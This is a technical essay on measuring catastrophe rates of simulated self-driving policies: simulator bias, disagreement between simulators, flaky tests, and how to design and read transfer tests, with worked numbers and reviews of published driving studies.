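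When an evaluator compares two policies, a sampling distribution tuned to the baseline's failures may miss the other policy's failures and make that policy look safer. The evaluator should test both policies on scenarios drawn from a mixture that covers the known weaknesses of each. To make a claim about training methods, the evaluator computes a weighted catastrophe rate for every training run and resamples the runs as before.

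### The assumed traffic

Every weight contains $p(x)$, and $p(x)$ comes from a model of traffic. If sharp cut-ins really occur in 1 of every 300 scenarios and not 1 in 1,000, the estimate should be 0.033% instead of 0.01%, and running more drives would never reveal the mistake. This is the main objection to the method, and it gets worse as the events get rarer, because recorded traffic contains few examples from which to estimate their frequency. (Errors in how the simulator models the car itself are a separate problem.)

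An ordinary simulated test depends just as much on the traffic model, because it draws scenarios from the same $p(x)$ without reporting their probabilities. With importance sampling, the evaluator can recalculate the estimate under other assumptions without repeating any drives. If cut-in rates of 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 300 are both plausible, the report can give a range of 0.003% to 0.033%, which is wider than the bootstrap interval and better reflects the uncertainty.

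Recorded driving can narrow the range. If 100,000 independent recorded scenes include 100 cut-ins, they give the frequency of cut-ins to within about 20%. By the rule of three, a danger that appears in none of them could still occur in up to 3 scenes per 100,000. If the policy always crashes in that situation, the true rate is up to 0.003 percentage points higher, almost a third of the original estimate.

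A comparison between two policies can be correct even if the traffic model is wrong. If both policies crash only in cut-ins, the ratio of their crash rates does not depend on how common cut-ins are. But if one crashes in cut-ins and the other on ramps, changing the assumed frequencies can change which policy has the lower crash rate.

Evaluators can start from real crashes instead of inventing dangerous scenarios. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced drivers with its own software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These percentages are shares of crashes that humans had, so they don't measure the software's crash rate per mile, and they leave out situations that only an automated car would get into.

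Even with these replies, a simulated rate has to be checked against road data before it can safely be quoted as a road rate, and that check is still weak for severe crashes. Waymo's three serious crashes are consistent with a rate between 0.2 and 3.2 per 100 million miles, so simulations that predicted 0.3 and 3 would both agree with the record.

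## What results from a single simulator leave open

Waymo can compare its simulations with its record on real roads. Most research policies have never driven on a road, so their catastrophe rates come only from simulation and reflect the simulator's errors.

### A bias that resampling cannot reveal

Let $R_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ be the catastrophe rate of policy $\pi$ over unlimited episodes in the simulator, and $R_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ its rate over the corresponding drives on real roads. The difference between them is the simulator bias:

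$$b(\pi) = R_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - R_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

A test with $n$ independent episodes then measures

$$\hat{p} = R_{\text{real}}(\pi) + b(\pi) + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the sampling error. As an estimate of the real rate, $\hat{p}$ has an expected squared error of

$$b(\pi)^2 + \frac{R_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\left(1-R_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right)}{n}$$

Running more episodes reduces sampling error but not the simulator's bias. The bootstrap also measures only sampling error, because every episode it resamples comes from the same simulator and has the same bias.

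Suppose a policy has 60 catastrophes in 3,000 simulated drives, a rate of 2% with an interval of 1.5% to 2.5%. In a tenth of the drives, the policy pulls out in front of a car that has to brake hard, and the car always does, because other drivers in this simulator always yield. If one real driver in five failed to brake in time, these drives would add 2 percentage points (assuming none of them was already a catastrophe), and the real rate would be 4%, well outside the interval.

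With 300,000 drives, the interval would narrow to 1.95% to 2.05% and still exclude the true rate of 4%. A test of 100 drives with two catastrophes would have given an exact interval of 0.2% to 7.0%, which includes 4%. In this example, the bias exceeds the standard error after about 50 drives, so most of the 3,000 drives only reduced sampling error that was already smaller than the bias.

The bias depends on the policy as well as the simulator. Training rewards whatever works in the simulator, so a policy trained among drivers who always yield can learn to pull out in front of them. A cautious policy tested in the same traffic would have little bias from this source.

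### Which way each source pushes the rate

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. It distinguishes "false confidence", where a simulator is milder than reality and hides failures, from "false alarms", where a simulated failure would not happen on the road. Most parts of a simulator can cause either.

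| Part of the simulator | Simulated rate too low if | Simulated rate too high if |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dynamics | tyres grip better than real ones | brakes are weaker than real ones |
| Sensor rendering | readings are free of glare, dirt and delay | artificial images confuse a network that copes with real ones |
| Contact handling | crashed vehicles separate too soon, so cost stops adding up | crashed vehicles stay stuck together |
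| Other drivers | they always yield | they follow recorded paths and never react |
| Scenario mix | dangerous layouts are too rare | dangerous layouts are too common |

Vehicle dynamics matter most when a car is near its limits. From 50 km/h, a car needs about 12 metres to stop with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and about 25 metres with 0.4. A brake that responds 0.2 seconds late adds almost 3 metres. Simple simulators often use a bicycle model, which treats the car as two wheels that always roll in the direction they point, so the car cannot skid. This makes it easier to control than a real car, whereas the car that Khanzada and Kwon simulated was harder to control because it had no brake.

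The basic MetaDrive policy receives exact distance readings, so its tests leave out most sensor errors. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, said that lighting, shadows and other sensor effects are costly or difficult to simulate faithfully. A simulator can therefore be good enough for testing how a car plans its path but not for testing how it perceives its surroundings. One participant said that a neural network may behave differently after engineers convert it to run on a vehicle's smaller computer.

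How a simulator handles contact can change the catastrophe rate even if the number of crashes stays the same. Under Tetteh and Fleming's 4d rule, for example, a crash is more likely to count as a catastrophe if the physics engine leaves the two cars pressed together.

Simulated drivers who never react cause false alarms. If the tested car brakes earlier than the human driver did in the recording, the car behind still follows its recorded path and runs into it.

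The scenario mix is the easiest source of error to correct if the evaluator knows the real mix. Suppose a policy has catastrophes in 5% of drives with a roundabout and 1% of drives without one. If the simulator puts roundabouts in 30% of drives, the overall rate is 2.2%. In a city where only 5% of drives include a roundabout, it would be 1.2%. Reweighting the drives, as in importance sampling, corrects for the difference in mix, but not for unrealistic behavior within a scenario, such as simulated drivers who always yield.

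A simulator's errors can also cancel out, so that it gives the right overall crash rate even though its crashes happen in the wrong places. The rate will then be wrong as soon as the policy or the traffic changes. Detecting this requires running the same scenarios outside the simulator and comparing the results one by one.

### The same tests in two simulators

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested a pedestrian warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They made the scene as similar as they could in both, with a straight road, one car and one pedestrian crossing from the right. Only the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed varied.

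A search algorithm looked for dangerous combinations and produced 400 scenarios in each simulator. A scenario counted as a safety violation if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system had failed to detect the danger. The researchers then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator.

| Where the search ran | Violations there | Repeated in the other simulator | New violations in the other simulator |
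|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 of 400 | 78 (34.1%) | 38 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 of 400 | 212 (89.8%) | 0 |

On the 400 PreScan scenarios, the same warning system had a violation rate of 57% in PreScan and 29% in Pro-SiVIC. The outcome changed in 47% of the scenarios, more than the 28-point difference between the rates, because 151 scenarios were violations only in PreScan and 38 only in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of the 151, the car and the pedestrian did not come dangerously close in Pro-SiVIC, although they started with the same speeds and positions as in PreScan. In the other 45, the system detected the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC.

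Pro-SiVIC had fewer violations than PreScan in the first row but more in the second (236 against 212). The search probably explains much of this reversal. It favours scenarios that are dangerous in the simulator where it runs, and some of them are dangerous only because of that simulator's peculiarities. Neither row therefore estimates how much the two simulators' violation rates would differ in ordinary traffic. In both simulators, the system failed in every generated scenario in which the car drove at 72 km/h or more.

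A high agreement rate between two simulators can hide that a policy fails in different scenarios in each. If the policy fails in 2% of scenarios in each simulator, and the failures are independent, the outcomes will still match in 96% of scenarios, nearly all of them passes.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving systems, each in a fast, simple simulator and a slower, more detailed one, and ran 592 scenarios in both. The outcomes matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other, but only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. So of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, fewer than one in ten failed in both.

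The simple simulators also missed many failures. In one test, another vehicle cuts in front of the car. Six searches in the fast simulator tried about 600 scenarios each and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator tried about half as many scenarios and found about 129 failures each. A developer using only the fast simulator would have had no sign that the system had trouble with cars cutting in.

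Lane-keeping failures found in one simulator also may not occur in others. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for roads on which three lane-keeping systems left their lane. They used three simulators (Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG) and called a failure valid if it occurred in all of them. When the search ran in a single simulator, 47% of the failures were valid on average. Searching in two at once raised the average to 70%, but with BeamNG and Donkey the share was 99% for one driving system and 25% for another.

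Before the search, the researchers had each system drive 16 preset roads ten times in every simulator, and no car left its lane. Differences between the simulators appeared only on roads hard enough to cause failures, which are also the roads that determine a catastrophe rate. Comparing the simulators on the preset roads alone would have made them seem interchangeable.

Even a failure in all three simulators does not prove that a policy would fail on the road. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat vehicles as rigid bodies, so they may share some errors.

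### Combining simulators

If simulators disagree, an evaluator may hope that averaging or otherwise combining their results will give a answer closer to reality. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Two is Better Than One*, using BeamNG and Udacity as "digital siblings" to predict failures in a third simulator, which models a particular 1:16 scale electric car. They grouped roads by shape, such as the number and sharpness of bends, and compared the groups' failure rates.

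The correlation between a single simulator and the third, target simulator ranged from 0.34 to 0.73. Combining the two simulators gave a higher correlation than either alone in four of six comparisons. In one case, a steering network made smaller errors in BeamNG than in the target simulator and larger errors in Udacity, so the two simulators were biased in opposite directions. Because the target is also a simulator, these results show how well simulators predict each other and only indirectly how well they predict a physical car.

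Biagiola and colleagues multiply the two simulators' failure probabilities, so a failure counts fully only when both simulators show it. This suits developers who don't want to chase false alarms, but it is the wrong choice for a safety claim because it can understate the risk. If cars fail on 20% of a certain kind of road in each simulator, the product is 4%. An evaluator who wants to avoid false confidence should report both rates and rely on the higher one.

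### Disagreement within one simulator

Two runs of the same test in the same simulator can also end differently. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between CARLA runs with identical starting conditions and events. Collisions and the load on the computer were major causes. A test is called flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA are potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found a share of only 1% to 5%, depending on how failure was defined.

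Flakiness makes it harder to measure the differences between simulators. If a scenario fails with probability $q$ in each run, two runs end differently with probability

$$2q(1-q)$$

which is at most 50%. If a third of scenarios were as unstable as that, two runs in the same simulator would disagree in about 17% of scenarios. One of the driving systems in the *SimFusion* tests used CARLA as its detailed simulator, and its outcomes differed between simulators in 21.5% of scenarios. In the worst case, then, much of this disagreement could be flakiness. An evaluator should first run every scenario several times in each simulator, to see how much disagreement repetition alone produces. Borg and colleagues ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result.

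The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests when building a dataset. An evaluator measuring a catastrophe rate should keep them, because a scenario that ends in a crash in three of ten repeats is dangerous and should count as 0.3 of a catastrophe.

### From the simulator to a physical car

The direct way to measure simulator bias is to run the same tests with a physical car. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this with a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles, and compared four set-ups.

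| Set-up | Motion of the car | What the driving system sees |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | simulated | simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | real | simulated |
| Mixed reality | real | real, with simulated objects added |
| Real drive | real | real |

In the two middle set-ups, the physical car drives around the room while infrared cameras track its position and pass it to the simulator, which draws the scene from that position. This lets researchers separate the sources of bias, because the first and second set-ups differ only in the car's motion, and the second and fourth differ only in the images the system receives.

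Pure simulation understated how much real drives vary because its vehicle dynamics were too perfect. Putting a real car in the loop made the motion more realistic but did not fix the sensor problem, which affected how the systems drove more than the motion did. Mixed reality came closest to reproducing the failures of real drives.

Results for policies tested only with exact distance readings call for caution, because those tests omit the source of error that mattered most here. The sources of error might rank differently for a full-size car. A model car on a track four metres wide seldom reaches speeds at which tyre grip or braking distance becomes critical, so the experiment probably understates how much vehicle dynamics matter on a motorway.

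### Scores from recorded driving

An evaluator can avoid simulated sensors by giving a policy observations recorded during human driving and measuring how far its actions are from the human's. This is an offline, or open-loop, test. In a closed-loop test, such as an ordinary simulated drive, the policy's actions affect what it observes next.

An offline test misses mistakes that build up. A policy that steers slightly too far left at every step has a small error on each recorded image, but in a closed-loop test it drifts out of its lane. The size of an error is also a poor measure of its danger. Steering half a metre too far left and half a metre too far right give the same error, even if there is a lorry on the left and an empty lane on the right.

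*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) measured how well offline scores predict closed-loop driving. It tested 82 models in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km, and compared each model's offline error with its driving score, calculated as on the CARLA Leaderboard.

| Offline measure | Correlation with driving score | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
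| Steering sorted into left, straight and right, counting mismatches | 0.22 | 5% |
| Share of steering errors above a tenth of the human's steering | 0.56 | 31% |
| New measure, with more weight on errors where the model is uncertain | 0.69 | 48% |

The new measure estimates uncertainty by running a model several times on each image with random parts of its network switched off. If the outputs differ a lot, the error on that image counts for more. This helps because recorded driving is mostly uneventful, so an ordinary average gives little weight to the few moments that could lead to a crash.

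Even these correlations may overstate how well the measures work. The 82 models were variants of one design, and Aich and colleagues deliberately made some of them worse by switching off 10% to 30% of the network during the test. Telling a damaged model from a good one is easier than ranking several good ones, which is what a developer usually needs to do. The researchers also tried the measures on a remote-controlled car. On its longer outdoor routes, an ordinary average of steering and speed errors predicted the driving score better than the new measure did.

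Offline scores are useful for deciding which policies to simulate first. They cannot replace a catastrophe rate, because the policy never controls the car in an offline test and so cannot cause a catastrophe.

### What one simulator can establish

Despite all this, a single simulator is a good tool for comparing policies. The measured difference between policies A and B estimates

$$R_{\text{real}}(A) - R_{\text{real}}(B) + b(A) - b(B)$$

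so any bias that the two policies share cancels out. If the simulated tyres grip too well and both policies brake in much the same way, the comparison may be sound even though both rates are too low.

The cancellation fails if one policy depends more than the other on something the simulator gets wrong. Suppose policy A never pulls out in front of other cars and has a catastrophe rate of 3% both in simulation and on the road. The policy from the earlier example has a rate of 2% in simulation and 4% on the road. The simulator would rank the two in the wrong order, and a larger test in the same simulator would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

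Tetteh and Fleming's result on Hard may have this kind of problem, because the variant's car often hardly moved. By default, MetaDrive's other cars wait until the tested car comes near, so a car that stays at its starting point is fairly safe. On a real road, another driver might hit it from behind. The bias could therefore be larger for the variant than for the baseline.

Repeatability is another advantage of simulators. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) points out that many testing methods assume the same input always produces the same behaviour. Regression testing, for example, runs a new version of a system through old tests to see whether anything has become worse. Nobody can bring back the same lorry at the same moment on a real road, but a simulator can if it is free of the faults that made some of Tetteh and Fleming's resets impossible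 to repeat.

A simulator can also rule out bad policies without putting anyone at risk. The September baseline had catastrophes in 26% of its drives on Medium, even though it received exact distance readings. If its real-world rate were 0.1%, the rate measured in MetaDrive would be 260 times too high. That is hard to believe, so the developer can reject the policy.

A single failed scenario is much weaker evidence, because only about a third of the PreScan violations and half of the single-simulator lane departures recurred elsewhere. Before redesigning a policy to fix one crash, a developer should check whether the crash also happens in another simulator. A low catastrophe rate is not sufficient grounds for accepting a policy, since the simulator may lack the conditions in which the policy fails.

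A single simulator can thus support a claim such as "on five-block MetaDrive maps at a traffic density of 0.2, policies trained with method A have fewer catastrophes than those trained with method B". Without the opening phrase about maps and traffic, this becomes a claim about driving in general, which needs evidence from outside MetaDrive.

### Official rules on simulator credibility

Regulators accept simulated tests only with evidence about the simulator itself. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible in five respects: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Guidelines from the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations use the same five criteria.

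Accuracy here means how well the simulation reproduces measured data, so the manufacturer has to compare simulated tests with physical ones. The manufacturer also has to identify the parameters that affect the results most. A catastrophe rate from MetaDrive alone could not meet the accuracy requirement, even with a million episodes, because there would be no physical measurements to compare it with.

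## Designing and reading a transfer test

A transfer test runs a finished policy, without further training, where the simulator, the map source or the traffic model differs from the one used in training. If the policy relies on a fault in its training simulator, such as traffic that always yields, a target without that fault can expose the problem. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Freeze every policy trained with either method.
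2. Choose a target that differs from the training simulator in a stated respect.
3. Translate the observations, the actions and the time step.
4. Check the translation with a simple reference controller.
5. Write down the catastrophe definition and the pass criterion.
6. Run both methods in both places.
7. Report how the catastrophe rates and the ranking of the methods changed.

The evaluator has to freeze more than the network's weights. Many training programs rescale each observation by its running average, and if those averages keep updating in the target environment, the policy adapts to it. Some policies also have settings that change their driving style without retraining, and the evaluator has to fix these before the test too.

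### Choosing what to change

A good target changes something the policy might depend on.

| What changes | Example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Map source | recorded city roads replace generated ones | reliance on road shapes that the generator favours |
| Traffic model | the other cars stop yielding | reliance on cooperative drivers |
| Physics | tyres grip less or brakes respond later | manoeuvres that need ideal dynamics |
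| Rendering | fog or low sun | reliance on the look of simulated images |

Some changes test nothing. Tetteh and Fleming's policies never receive images, so fog in the rendering would not change any of their inputs.

Changing everything at once makes a transfer test harder, but the result is difficult to explain. Suppose a policy has catastrophes in 10% of drives in its training simulator and 30% in a target with new maps and new physics. The rate is 12% with only the new maps and 13% with only the new physics. If the two effects added up, the combined rate would be 15%. The other 15 points come from the combination, perhaps because the new maps have sharp bends that are dangerous only on slippery tyres. Testers need all three results to see this, because the single-change tests miss most of the danger and the combined test does not separate the causes.

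Changes can also cancel out. Harder maps with gentler traffic might leave the rate at 10%, which would look like perfect transfer. Testing every combination of four changes takes 16 set-ups, including the original. A smaller plan uses six: the training simulator, four targets with one change each, and one target with all four.

### Connecting the policy to the target

Even two set-ups within MetaDrive can have incompatible observations. Li and colleagues gave their policies 240 distance readings. For recorded scenes, Keswani and Bhattacharyya used 120, plus 12 readings for the road edges and ten waypoints along the route. A policy trained on the first format cannot run on the second until someone writes code to supply the missing values. Once the observation has the length the policy expects, the program will run even if that code swaps left and right or gives angles in degrees instead of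 radians.

Actions also have to be matched between simulators. MetaDrive takes one number for both accelerating and braking, while CARLA has separate throttle and brake inputs. The evaluator should match the resulting acceleration, because half throttle can accelerate two simulated cars differently. The policy should also act at the rate it was trained at. If it was trained at 10 steps a second and the simulator runs at 20, it should choose an action every second step and hold it in between.

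A simple reference controller can reveal many of these errors. It might steer towards the lane centre and brake for obstacles, using the same translated observations and actions as the policy. The evaluator runs it in both simulators on a straight road, on left and right bends, and behind a stopped car. If it leaves the road only in the target simulator, the code may have reversed the steering. If it needs 14 metres to stop in one simulator and 20 in the other, either the brake translation is wrong or the physics differs. The controller uses only a few of the inputs, so the evaluator should also build the same scene in both simulators and compare every value in the observations.

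Replaying the human driver is a useful reference for tests on recorded scenes. In Keswani and Bhattacharyya's tests, the replayed human reached the destination in every scene but was counted as leaving the road in 2% of scenes from Waymo and 1% of scenes from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives in four cities. The replay also completed only 82% of the route on average on Waymo and 91% on nuPlan. It should score 100%, because they define completion as the distance driven divided by the recorded distance. Either the replay or the measure does not work quite as described, so the policies' completion figures are less reliable too.

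The evaluator should finish all repairs to the translation before running the policies, because adjusting the code until a policy drives well turns the target into a development set.

### Fixing the definition and the pass criterion

Tetteh and Fleming define a catastrophe as an episode with a cost above 100, a threshold that would not work on recorded Waymo scenes. These last about nine seconds, or 90 steps at MetaDrive's usual rate. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, no episode could exceed 100, so every policy would have a catastrophe rate of zero. In a simulator with 20 steps a second, the same threshold would mean five seconds of unsafe driving instead of ten. Defining catastrophes in physical units avoids both problems.

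The rules for ending an episode also have to match. Harmel, Paras and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Is All You Need*, trained a policy in a simulator that stopped at the first collision or departure from the route. To compare it with published policies whose episodes always ran to the last step, they added an evaluation mode without early endings. They had also seen an ending rule change how a policy drove. When their policy could observe its distance to the goal, it learned to steer into danger just before arriving, because the episode would end before it crashed. In a target environment where driving continues past the goal, a policy like that would probably crash.

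Each group's policies drove only in that group's own simulator and scenes, so this was not a transfer test even though the rules matched. Harmel and colleagues report a failure rate of 1.06% for their best policy, compared with 2.45% for the best published one. But their policy trained only by imitating human drivers failed in 21.42% of scenes, while the other group's equivalent failed in 3.64%. Since similar methods differed this much, differences in data, simulators or training details could easily explain the smaller gap between the best policies. Running both methods in both simulators and on both sets of scenes rules out the simulator and the scenes as explanations.

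The pass criterion depends on the claim. A claim about one policy could pass if the upper end of the 95% interval for the policy's catastrophe rate in the target is below 5%. A claim about training methods could pass if the new method has a lower catastrophe rate than the baseline in the target and the interval for the difference excludes zero. Requiring the same rate in both environments would usually be too strict, since the target may have harder roads.

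### When the rate shifts and when the ranking reverses

Suppose researchers train 20 policies with method A and 20 with method B, run all 40 in both simulators, and find that both sets do worse in the target simulator.

| | Training simulator | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 20% | 35% |
| Method B | 12% | 22% |
| Difference (B minus A, points) | −8 | −13 |

If the rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, each difference has a margin of error of about 6 points. The researchers can therefore say that method B has fewer catastrophes than method A in both simulators. They cannot quote 12% as B's general catastrophe rate, because the rate nearly doubled in the target and might double again elsewhere. The gap in points grew mainly because both rates rose, so they should also report the relative reduction, which hardly changed (40% in training and 37% in the target).

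Now suppose the target had given a different result.

| | Training simulator | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 20% | 25% |
| Method B | 12% | 34% |
| Difference (B minus A, points) | −8 | +9 |

B is safer only in the training simulator, and neither policy can be called safer in general. A is the better choice if the target is closer than the training simulator to the roads where the car will drive. Averaging the two differences gives +0.5 points, which would hide the reversal. B apparently depends more than A on something that changed, and tests that change one thing at a time could show what it is.

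The difference shifts by 17 points when the ranking reverses. To compute an interval for this shift, the evaluator resamples whole training runs, keeping each run's two rates together because the same policy produced both. If the rates in the two simulators have a correlation of 0.5 across runs, the margin for the shift is again about 6 points, so the shift is unlikely to be due to chance. A difference of +2 points in the target simulator would neither confirm the original ranking nor establish the opposite one.

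### How often rankings have held

The results in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) resemble the first invented case. The paper tests policies trained on 10 to 50,000 maps, some with a little human driving data, in two traffic settings labelled IDM and HR. IDM is the intelligent driver model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead. For nine policies, collision rates ranged from 7.6% to 46.6% with IDM and from 8.7% to 50.1% with HR. Eight of the nine had higher collision rates with HR, but all nine ranked in the same order in both settings.

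The order was easy to preserve because most of these policies had such different results. The definition of a collision had more effect on the order of the best two. With IDM, the policy trained on 50,000 maps had fewer collisions than the one trained on 10,000 (7.6% against 9.0%), but more at-fault collisions (3.8% against 3.2%). The same reversal occurred with HR, although the differences in at-fault collisions are small enough to be chance.

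Keswani and Bhattacharyya found that rankings were much less stable when they took policies trained on one dataset and ran them on the other without further training. They replayed both datasets in MetaDrive, so the roads and traffic changed but the simulator did not. The table gives the average costs of policies trained on Waymo scenes, without and with the network that predicts safety violations. The five methods are different ways of training under a cost limit.

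| Training method | Waymo scenes: without, with predictor | nuPlan scenes: without, with predictor |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00, 1.52 | 2.13, 0.86 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03, 1.54 | 2.85, 1.61 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15, 1.22 | 9.70, 3.25 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61, 1.60 | 2.50, 4.56 |
| P3O | 1.96, 1.25 | 3.23, 1.79 |

The predictor's effect on cost kept its direction for three of the five methods and reversed for TRPO-PID and OnCRPO. For policies trained on nuPlan and tested on Waymo, it kept its direction for two of five. In total, the effect had the same direction on both datasets in five of ten cases, no better than chance. Some of the differences on the training dataset were small, and variation between training runs may account for some of the reversals.

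The predictor lowered cost in all four combinations only for PPO-Lagrangian. But in the transfer from Waymo to nuPlan, PPO-Lagrangian reached its destination in only 49% of scenes with the predictor, compared with 65% without it, and completed 52% of the route, compared with 74%. Some of the lower cost may therefore come from driving less, as with the inactive policies on Hard.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that policies transfer better from Waymo to nuPlan than from nuPlan to Waymo, and suggest that Waymo's greater variety explains this. Waymo's scenes average 85 vehicles, compared with 52 in nuPlan, and have longer routes and more junctions. Because the two datasets differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell from them which difference matters.

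### Gigaflow on three benchmarks

The largest test of this kind used Gigaflow, a simulator that Apple researchers built for self-play. In self-play, a policy trains among copies of itself, as in the work of Cornelisse and colleagues. For *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with up to 150 road users in each world. They then ran it on three outside benchmarks without further training.

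| Benchmark | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier system | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | 94.7 | 88.3 | rule-based cars and staged hazards |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 | IDM cars following lane centres |
| Waymax, a simulator for Waymo scenes | 99.2 | 94.3 | IDM cars following recorded paths |

This is a strong result because the earlier systems had been trained or designed for their particular benchmark. The scores all go up to 100, but they measure different things. Running a red light lowers the score almost as much as hitting a vehicle in CARLA, but doesn't affect it in nuPlan. A higher score also doesn't always mean fewer collisions. On one set of CARLA routes, the Gigaflow policy scored 93 and the best earlier system scored 90, but the Gigaflow policy had a slightly higher rate of collisions with vehicles (0.07 against 0.06).

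Cusumano-Towner and colleagues left the policy unchanged but changed other parts of the test setup. They translated each benchmark's scene into Gigaflow's format and ran Gigaflow alongside the benchmark. nuPlan requires a planned path instead of an immediate action, so at every step they briefly simulated all the cars in Gigaflow and submitted the resulting path. In CARLA, they changed the code to supply exact positions and removed pedestrians after collisions to avoid a bug. In Waymax, they applied a fix for the other cars and gave the policy the human driver's final position as a goal, followed by two more goals further along the road. Each choice is defensible, but another team might have chosen differently and got a different score.

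The researchers also reviewed every collision in nuPlan and Waymax. They judged all 15 collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 scenes to be unavoidable or caused by others. Waymax had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. By their account, 78 were already under way when the scene began, 104 came from unavoidable behaviour by other cars, and only five were avoidable and the policy's fault.

The collision rate is therefore 0.42% before the collisions are reviewed and 0.01% after. Only the first figure can be compared with the 4.59% for the best earlier Waymax system, because nobody reviewed that system's collisions in the same way. For reference, the replayed human drivers have a collision rate of 0.61%. Real drivers do not crash that often in eight seconds, so many of these collisions must be artifacts of the benchmark.

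The Gigaflow policy's absolute collision rate did not transfer. In its own simulator, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. In about 98 hours of Waymax scenes, it had one collision every half hour. Counting only the five avoidable collisions still gives one every 20 hours, nearly 8,000 times as often as incidents in Gigaflow. The comparison is rough, because the Gigaflow test used the safest driving settings for every car and made vehicles appear slightly larger to one another, but 17.5 years would still have been a very poor prediction for Waymax.

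Some benchmarks were newer to the policy than others. It had trained on 128 stretched, flipped or otherwise altered versions of eight CARLA maps, so the CARLA test changed the traffic and scenarios more than the roads. The researchers also report that fixing bugs in Gigaflow during development improved the benchmark scores, so they evidently looked at those scores before the policy was final. That makes the benchmarks partly development sets.

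### A policy moved between towns

Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented a training method meant to keep a policy safe when the town, traffic or weather changes. The policy, trained in CARLA's Town10HD at night, in heavy rain and fog, succeeded in 91.2% of drives there and, without further training, in 100% of drives in Town05. The higher success rate in an unfamiliar town suggests that Town05's routes or conditions were easier. Both towns come with CARLA and use the same physics, so this is closer to a test on held-out roads than to a test in a different simulator.

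In Town02, the full method succeeded in 85.0% of drives, and two simpler versions succeeded in 72.1% and 80.3%. The full method adapts to the new town by aligning the policy's actions, attention and uncertainty with those from the old town, so the 85.0% measures how well the method adapts rather than how often a frozen policy would succeed.

The evidence for improved safety is weaker than the evidence for improved success. The full method had 0.005 collisions per kilometre in Town02, compared with 0.006 and 0.007 for the simpler versions. If collisions are independent, distinguishing a rate of 0.005 from 0.006 with 80% power takes about 86,000 km of driving per version. In a separate comparison, Uddin and colleagues removed the alignment step, and the collision rate stayed at 0.006. The driving score fell from 214.3 to 194.1, but these scores are on a different scale from the 94.1 in Town10HD,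 since CARLA's usual score cannot exceed 100.

### Training again is replication

Tetteh and Fleming list their MetaDrive and Bullet Safety-Gym results together under the heading "Cross-environment evaluation". They trained new policies in Bullet and tested them there, but did not test the MetaDrive policies in Bullet. The Bullet result, which showed no clear difference between the methods, is therefore a replication of the training method in a second environment rather than a transfer test.

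Replication shows whether a training method works again elsewhere. If the vision-language signal had also clearly reduced catastrophes in Bullet, the claim about the method would have been stronger. But every policy would still have been tested in the simulator it trained in, so each could have exploited that simulator's faults. Conversely, a method might transfer well from MetaDrive to real roads and still give no benefit in a room full of puddles.

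A sensible transfer test would run the 20 policies from Hard on recorded Waymo scenes in MetaDrive, with a new catastrophe definition that suits nine-second episodes. Running 1,000 scenes per policy would take about 1.8 million steps, or around eight hours at 60 steps a second, the speed of baseline training on Hard. The test would need no new training, but someone would have to supply the observations that the policies take as input. Running the MetaDrive policies in Bullet instead would not help much, because the Bullet task has no lanes or traffic.

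### Doubts about a transfer result

If a policy fails in the target environment, its developers may blame the translation. The reference controller and the baseline method each address a different part of this objection. If catastrophe rates rise from 10% to 90% for both the tested method and the baseline, a translation error is a likely cause. If only one method's rate rises this way, an error is less likely but still possible, because the two methods may rely on different inputs.

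The evaluator can measure the effect of the translation by reproducing its limitations in the training simulator. Suppose the target supplies 120 distance readings and the code estimates the other 120. The evaluator deletes the readings that the target lacks from the training simulator's output, estimates them with the same code and tests the policy again. If the catastrophe rate there rises from 10% to 40%, the poorer observations could explain much of a similar rise in the target. If it stays at 10%, the rise in the target is more likely to come from differences in the roads, traffic or physics.

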